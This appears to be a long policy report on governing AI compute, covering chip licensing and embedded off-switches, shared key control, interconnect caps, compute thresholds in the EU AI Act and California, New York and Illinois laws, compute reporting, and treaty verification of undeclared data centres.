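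An owner who expected to be cut off might also stockpile licences. To prevent this, a regulator could refuse to issue new ones until the chip had signed a statement that it had used the old ones.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, although he could not tell how much secure memory was free.

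### Commercial precedents

RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to activate accelerators already built into Intel's Xeon server processors. Intel's documentation for the system (2022) covers attestation and "meter certificates" as well as the locks. The product does not seem to have lasted. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a report that Intel was discontinuing it, and the public code repository closed in November 2025. Intel may have ended it for commercial reasons, so its end doesn't count against the technology. But a customer who didn't pay Intel still had a working processor, whereas an owner without a governance licence would have a nearly unusable chip.

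NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which lets virtual machines share a physical GPU, comes closer to that. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts. According to NVIDIA's guide to version 14, programs that use CUDA slow down after 20 minutes without a licence and stop working after 24 hours. This protects the revenue NVIDIA earns from ordinary businesses, which is much easier than stopping a smuggler who can take the hardware apart.

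### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware licence depends on a few checks, and an attacker might skip one by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right instant. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right.

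When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, adds the new allowance and subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic, and the resulting errors ruin the whole chip's calculations. The chip has to switch itself off because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room.

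The random numbers are 128 bits long. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed the licence for every block twice a day for five years, the chance that a new number would match an old licence would be about 1 in 10^25.

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. A compact published design for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks make up the 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors given earlier.

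The rounding leaves about 4,000 transistors per block for the random-number generator, the counter and the logic that the block controls. Ansari considers this tight once designers add glitch detectors and defences against attackers who infer secrets from a circuit's power use. The power-use defences matter less for Petrie's main design, because its blocks store only a public key and have no secret to leak. Even blocks five times as large would take up 2.5 percent of the chip.

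Having so many blocks makes the chips harder to unlock. To unlock 10,000 chips, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks in each one, more than 50 million circuits in total, without damaging the logic beside them. The main adversary Petrie considers, a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, could spend less than $20 per circuit.

Having many blocks doesn't help if they all share the same mistake, or if an attacker finds a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes having auditors check the full layout and mixing several block designs on each chip. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authorising body share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 that the block has picked at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Petrie estimates that this would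 take about a year at one guess per second. That estimate assumes a typical request. An attacker who could keep asking for new requests until most of the 50 bits were already known would need much less time.

### Limiting the links between chips

RAND's "fixed set" proposal would limit how many chips can work together by letting them communicate at full speed only within an approved group. Ansari describes a related idea to cap traffic outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second, which CNAS discussed after a Commerce Department request for comment. An H100's NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes per second. Under such a cap, a buyer could run finished models or train small ones but would struggle to combine many groups for a large training run. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and offline licensing among the features that could qualify a chip for export.

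The effect of capping how fast chips can send data outside their group depends heavily on the group's size. Each training step of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model produces about 140 gigabytes of weight adjustments, at two bytes each. With a common method of combining adjustments, each group must send about twice that amount. If every chip could send 1 gigabyte per second outside its group, a group of 16 would need about 18 seconds to send its data, compared with 5.7 seconds for an entire step on the real cluster. A group of 256 would need about one second, so the cap would hardly slow training.

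Low-communication training weakens the cap even for small groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining results with the others. INTELLECT-1, a language model trained across several continents, combined results once every 38 minutes, according to research that Ansari cites. An 18-second exchange every 38 minutes would take less than 1 percent of the time.

In the simplest form of this method, each group of chips must hold the whole model, so a fixed set would still limit the model's size. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each could train a model with at most 80 billion weights. Seventy-two such chips, the number in one of NVIDIA's current racks, could train one with up to 360 billion. By April 2026, when Ansari wrote, startups had pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights on hardware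 spread across continents, and it was unclear whether the method could keep up with frontier models.

Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while permitting scientific computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in its plan for a global "pause button", although Ansari quotes its description of the long-term value of networking limits as "increasingly questionable". The plan also includes FLOP caps, which would stop a chip after a preset number of operations. Unless the chips combined their counts, these caps would not limit the size of a training run, because a developer could spread the work over more chips.

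### Who would hold the keys

Whoever controls the licences can stop other people's chips from working. In Petrie's firmware design, a regulator signs the licences, but the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer could replace that key with its own. Petrie would rather manufacturers did not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still distribute the licences through their existing servers.

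If one government held the key for signing licences, every foreign owner would depend on that government. If the chip instead accepted only licences signed by at least k of n named parties, owners would depend less on any single government. A thief would then have to steal k keys to forge a licence, but all renewals would stop if n − k + 1 parties lost their keys or refused to sign.

| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Lost keys or refusals that stop renewals |
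|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

The last row uses the two-thirds share that Petrie gives as an example. Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes licences harder to forge but makes it easier to lock users out. Because licences expire, governments can disable chips by refusing to sign renewals. If four of five governments had to sign, any two could disable every chip this way. Ansari mentions proposals under which several jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone disabled a chip. With expiring licences, requiring all five governments to agree would mean letting any one of them renew, so a single stolen key would be enough to unlock the chips.

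The theft of a private key would be especially hard to remedy in the embedded design, where the public key is part of the circuit. An owner cannot change the public key, but nobody else can replace it either. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case keys are lost. He also wants licences to last for days, so that a network failure does not immediately stop legitimate work. This would also let stolen chips run for longer.

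The parties would need to update the rules as well, for instance when better algorithms made an old compute limit too generous. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls for rules that decision-makers can change without new hardware. In FlexHEG, where enough designated parties must approve each update, the procedure could resemble secure boot:

1. Each party examines the new rules and signs their hash.
2. The guarantee processor compares the signatures with its stored list of parties and checks that there are enough.
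3. It installs the rules and raises a stored version number, so that nobody can restore the old ones.

Different kinds of update could require different parties' approval, and an update could change who approves later ones. This would make it possible to replace a party whose key had been stolen. But if three signatures out of five were enough, three governments could also remove the other two. Requiring more signatures to change the list of approvers would make this harder.

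### The dispute over back doors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

A few days later David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, set out the company's position in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in off-switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

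Supporters of licensing respond by proposing open designs and shared control. Petrie, for example, would have auditors take apart a sample of finished chips. This answers the fear of hidden functions well, but it does not remove Reber's objection, because licensing only works if an outside party can disable the chip. His argument is strongest against a system with a single key. Shared control would make licences much harder to forge, though a flaw in the chip could still let an attacker block legitimate work.

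Renewals could also leak data, because a compromised chip could hide pieces of a model in the supposedly random numbers it sends out. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks sent out a 16-byte number, the chip would export 160 kilobytes per renewal, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would export 16 gigabytes. Petrie acknowledges that this risk may worry the operators of data centres with no outside connection.

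Reliability is another difficulty, because using many blocks makes a chip harder to attack but also more likely to fail. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of locking by mistake, about 1 percent of chips would fail every year, and an owner of 100,000 chips would lose roughly 1,000. Petrie expects that existing methods for testing other chip components can reduce this risk.

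The political objections are harder to solve with engineering. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that lets a few producing states disable those chips. A government could withhold licences from its political opponents, or large AI companies could lobby for conditions that smaller competitors cannot meet. Shared control between governments would not protect a company from its own government if the others had no interest in the case.

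The best argument for licensing is that it could replace broader restrictions. A government that can cut off one dishonest buyer has less reason to ban sales to a whole country. In its December working paper, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. The exemption could appeal to buyers who expect to lose access otherwise, but those who can already purchase unrestricted chips have little to gain from it.

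In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was planning a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act addresses chip location, but the committee's version did not require a remote shut-off. A licence check only at start-up would be weaker than a usage allowance, because a chip could keep running without a new licence as long as its owner left it on.

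## Using the measurements in law and in agreements between states

Current laws use compute figures to decide which developers must publish safety plans, report incidents and answer a regulator's questions. This is milder than using a licence to stop a chip from working. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all set compute thresholds for these duties, but only the EU requires developers to send the figure to a regulator.

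### Four laws with compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that in practice this means the estimated compute and the method of calculating it. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider has not notified it.

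At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and perform another 4.8 × 10^25 in the two weeks after that. The duty to notify in advance is therefore more useful than notification afterwards. It is also realistic, because developers allocate computing power before training starts and so can know early that they will cross the threshold, according to the Act's recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

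California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. A developer falls under the law once it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. Before releasing the model, it must publish a transparency report. The required details include the release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute.

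SB 53 also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue test. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

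| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Must the developer report its compute? | Yes, within two weeks | No | No | No |
| Regular filings by large developers | Notification for each model above the threshold | Summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a disclosure statement every year |
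| Recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Outside check | The Commission | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The states also require reports of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

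Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs and may have no financial interest in the developer. But the audit covers the safety framework and the transparency reports, and SB 315 does not require the auditor to recount the operations. The audit requirement also applies only to large frontier developers. If a company's only large model used 1.1 × 10^26 operations but the company recorded 9 × 10^25, it would not have to hire an auditor who might find the error.

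The states could fix much of this without new legislation. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agency could require the disclosure statement to include training compute. New York's office may also add reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

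### What cloud providers could add

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider holds records of their use. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required operators of computer clusters to identify their customers and to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The bill never became law, and the three state laws now in place impose no comparable duties on cloud providers.

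Billing records are enough to calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute. If a company rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, it can perform at most 1.04 × 10^26 16-bit operations. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 4.1 × 10^25. The provider can report the number of chips, their model and the hours without looking at the customer's code.

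The reporting level would have to be well below the legal threshold because a developer could divide its work among several providers. If providers reported every customer whose upper limit exceeded 10^25, a developer would need at least ten providers to reach 10^26 unnoticed. The regulator would still need reliable identities to recognise one developer behind several shell companies.

A low reporting level would also catch many innocent customers. Ten thousand chips pass an upper limit of 10^25 in less than 12 days, even if they are used only to answer users' questions. A provider's report is therefore most useful for checking a developer's own declaration, and it is no help with developers that own their data centres.

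### A usable compute report

A regulator needs a forecast before training begins, a correction if the plan changes substantially, and a final figure when training ends. The next table outlines a final report for an imaginary model.

| Part of the report | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.2 × 10^25 operations | Public |
| Uncertainty | 10 percent either way, with 95 percent confidence | Public |
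| Definition | Algorithmic operations, including private synthetic data but not discarded experiments | Public |
| Breakdown | Pretraining 7.4 × 10^25, reinforcement learning 1.2 × 10^25, synthetic data 0.6 × 10^25 | Regulator |
| Method | Calculated from the model's design and checked against chip-hours and measured utilisation | Method public, inputs for the regulator |
| Devices | IDs of 40,000 accelerators, with 64 million chip-hours and a list of periods without readings | Regulator |
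| Signatures | A responsible executive, and the chips themselves where they support it | Regulator |
| Evidence | Hashes of the training records, code and saved weights | Hashes for the regulator, files kept by the developer |

The device list lets the regulator check whether another developer has claimed the same chip-hours and whether a cloud provider's records agree. The hashes prevent the developer from rewriting its records after an inspector asks for them. Because the chips' signatures cover only their readings, an executive also signs, which makes a person answerable for everything the chips cannot measure, such as which jobs belonged to the model.

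Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chip-hours and utilisation reveal a company's costs, and the breakdown reveals its training strategy. The three state laws already let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The same procedure would suit compute reports.

If New York or Illinois simply added compute to the disclosure statement, a developer that gave false information would face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The laws' other penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, would be a stronger deterrent, but they are also small compared with the cost of the imaginary training run, about $128 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

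### When the margin of error crosses the limit

With a 10 percent error, the hypothetical developer's true figure probably lies between 8.3 × 10^25 and 10.1 × 10^25. The state threshold of 10^26 falls inside this range, so the regulator needs a rule for doubtful cases. The table compares three possible rules, with figures in units of 10^25.

| The model counts as above the limit if | Lowest reported figure affected, with a 10 percent error | With a 30 percent error | Decision on 9.2 |
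|---|---|---|---|
| The reported figure exceeds 10 | 10 | 10 | Below |
| The upper end of the range exceeds 10 | 9.1 | 7.7 | Above |
| The lower end of the range exceeds 10 | 11.1 | 14.3 | Below |

Using the reported figure is simple, but it ignores the uncertainty and tempts developers to choose whichever assumptions give a low result. Using the lower end is worse, because a developer could escape the law by measuring badly. Using the upper end rewards careful measurement, but it would cover this model even though the true figure has only about a 4 percent chance of exceeding the limit, if errors are normally distributed. That chance would be 19 percent if the developer's 10 percent meant one standard error, so a report has to include the confidence level.

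A reasonable compromise is to let a developer whose range has an upper end above the limit either accept the legal duties or submit a more precise count within, say, 30 days. Many would accept the duties, which consist mainly of publishing and reporting. To fine a developer for ignoring the law, a regulator should have to show that even the lower end was above the limit, since a fine needs stronger evidence than a request for documents.

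In this example, any error below 8.7 percent would be small enough to show that the model is below the limit. With an error of 5 percent, the range would be 8.7 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25. Expensive measurements are worthwhile only near a threshold. Greater precision would not change the same model's status under EU rules, because its computing power is about nine times the EU's threshold.

No measurement can settle a disagreement about what to count. Suppose that every operation in the developer's records is exactly right:

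| What the total includes | Total (operations) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning only | 8.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus private synthetic data, as reported | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| As reported, plus 1.5 × 10^25 for discarded experiments | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| As reported, plus activations recomputed during pretraining | 1.17 × 10^26 | Yes |

The state laws expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data, discarded experiments or recomputation, so a developer and a regulator could agree on every figure in this table and still disagree about whether the law applies. The Commission has published accounting rules, and the states would gain more from doing the same than from commissioning a more accurate counter.

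### Training compute as a measure of risk

Even a precise, well-defined total of training compute is useful only if models trained with more of it tend to be more dangerous. Four developments weaken that connection.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. Over the same three years, the largest runs would grow 64-fold if they kept growing fourfold a year. A fixed threshold would then miss some models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while covering many far behind the frontier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

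Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without adding much to the total computation used to train it. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be below the states' threshold. Its model might still solve harder problems than one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations of pretraining alone.

Distillation can cheaply give a small model many of a large one's abilities. New York's original RAISE Act addressed this problem by also covering models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered models distilled with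 28 times less computation than the main threshold. The amended act has no such clause.

The fourth development is that users can often get better answers from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. A user who requested 1,000 attempts of that length would use about 2 × 10^17 operations on one question, and the model's training compute would stay the same. Chip counters would record this work, but it does not count under any of the four laws.

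The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are a first filter. A developer can calculate its compute before training begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. The calculation also takes little effort, and the threshold exempts nearly all smaller developers. The EU corrects some of the filter's errors by hearing providers' objections and designating models case by case. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

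This defence is convincing where crossing a threshold leads to a report and a closer look, because a harmless model above the threshold then creates only some paperwork for its developer. Dangerous models below the threshold are the more serious problem, and regulators need other ways to find them, such as incident reports and capability tests. The states' revenue test leaves another gap, because it exempts well-funded start-ups with few sales from most of the duties, however much compute they use.

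A compute threshold is easier to defend as a way of choosing whom to examine than as the rule itself, which it becomes in a treaty that caps training compute. Baker and colleagues warn that even if states could reliably verify a limit on operations, they would need a separate analysis to show whether the limit reduced the risk. Their verification methods can also support other rules, such as a requirement to test a model for its usefulness in building weapons before releasing it widely.

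### A national account of computing

To check a state's declarations, a treaty body would calculate how much computation the state's declared chips could have performed, subtract what the state reported as training, inference and idle time, and investigate any remainder.

A small percentage error in an account of computing use can hide a large number of operations. One million chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform 7.8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. A 5 percent error could conceal 3.9 × 10^26 operations, almost four times a limit of 10^26. The error would have to be below 1.3 percent for the account to reveal one forbidden run of 10^26 operations.

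Inspectors could make the task easier by measuring smaller groups of chips separately instead of the whole country at once. A group of 5,000 such chips cannot reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If the state could prove that its groups did not exchange training data, inspectors could tolerate a much larger error in each group's measurement. A treaty might therefore benefit more from reliable monitoring of the links between clusters than from a very precise operation counter.

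Nuclear inspection, which also starts from declared accounts, offers a precedent for dealing with states that refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors do not always have to catch a violation directly, since others can presume one if a state obstructs inspectors. A compute treaty could likewise make it a breach to block an inspection or leave a failed attestation unexplained.

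The comparison with nuclear safeguards has limits. Inspectors can still find and weigh uranium and plutonium after a state diverts them, whereas a finished computation leaves only a file, which anyone can copy and hide. Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, but ordinary businesses use them in very large numbers, and an inspector who examines what the chips are running may learn valuable secrets. A compute treaty would also need to specify how much undeclared computation inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

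### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide treaty verification into four questions. Were the declared models and their outputs produced the way the state claims? Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the treaty requires? Is all the computing time at known data centres accounted for? Does the state have hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips? An operation counter mainly helps answer the third question, so even a perfect counter would leave most of the verification to other methods.

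They propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
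| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether declared work adds up to the total | Nobody has solved all the technical problems, and the analysis needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through narrow, confidential channels | A small and loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie successfully, and governments could abuse lie-detection technology |
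| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Other states find it hard to verify the findings |

The analysis is a RAND working paper that draws partly on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could evade the three hardware-based layers until research has advanced substantially. The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

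The scheme's main attraction is redundancy. If each of the six layers had an even chance of exposing a violation and all worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 98 percent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is fair when comparing the layers that rely on hardware with those that rely on people, but less so within each group. A security service that kept the project to a small circle of loyal staff would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. A flaw in the trusted computers that analyse the evidence could affect both taps and sensors. In the worst case, if all three layers in each group failed together, the six layers would provide only as much protection as two independent ones, and the chance of detection would be 75 percent.

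Baker and colleagues note that verification can also do harm by leaking sensitive information, slowing innovation or concentrating power. They recommend particular caution with devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Hardware that rivals could trust

Rival states would accept chip-based evidence only if they trusted the same device, or at least trusted different parts of it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine how FlexHEG could meet this condition. They expect states would need an international body to standardise the design, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. This body would also have to decide which chips are powerful enough to matter.

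The quickest route is to adapt existing security products and let international experts review them. However, companies designed those products, often in a hurry, to resist commercial threats, and a review may miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If rivals designed a new device together, each would have to justify every choice to the others, which would make such flaws harder to introduce. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure, because experts can verify a processor's logic more rigorously than a physical barrier.

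If states cannot work together, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also add its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent, which they consider tolerable. The risk of sabotage by one corrupt processor would remain.

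Each bloc could design the enclosure that protects the other bloc's chips, which would give both a reason to make it as strong as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processor, since a hidden flaw in its licensing function could let one side restrict the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie consider several uses for such a system: keeping powerful models away from malicious users, verifying safety standards for training, checking military AI, and giving states guarantees about the balance of power and their own sovereignty. They distinguish agreements based on verification from those in which the chips enforce a shared set of rules. For the second kind, they propose that each update to the rules expire after a limited time, with a permanent baseline of rules as a fallback. This would reduce the harm if the parties deadlock and cannot gather the approvals needed for an update.

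The paper's appendix also contains a simple model of when states would stay in an agreement. In the model, an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions. But the model uses binary actions and outcomes, so it is weak evidence of how governments would behave in a crisis.

### Undeclared data centres

According to Aarne and Petrie, a state can defeat the hardware in three main ways: corrupting its manufacture, tampering with it in a known data centre, or diverting it to a secret one. The register of factories and chips addresses diversion by tracking each chip from production to its declared location.

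The register would have to be very accurate. Suppose the world's factories made 5 million accelerators a year and 1 percent went missing from the register. Those 50,000 chips, running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days. For the same run to take at least a year, no more than about 8,000 chips, or 0.16 percent, could go missing. Honest owners would have to document every broken or scrapped chip, because a false report of such a loss would be the easiest way to hide a chip.

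Aarne and Petrie think the register could probably leave out consumer graphics cards, and they accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain. They do not expect this to prevent states from governing the most powerful models. That judgement depends on those models continuing to need very large clusters, a need that better algorithms and low-communication training could both reduce.

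Other evidence can make up for gaps in the register. At the power consumption given earlier for H100 servers, 50,000 chips would draw about 64 megawatts before cooling, and a project of that size needs many engineers and suppliers. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for such sites and report them to the international body, as they do for nuclear weapons technology. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open sources useful supplements that could not verify compliance alone. A state could divide the chips among 20 buildings of about 3 megawatts each, which would be much harder to spot from the air. Inspectors would then depend more on chip records and on people willing to talk.
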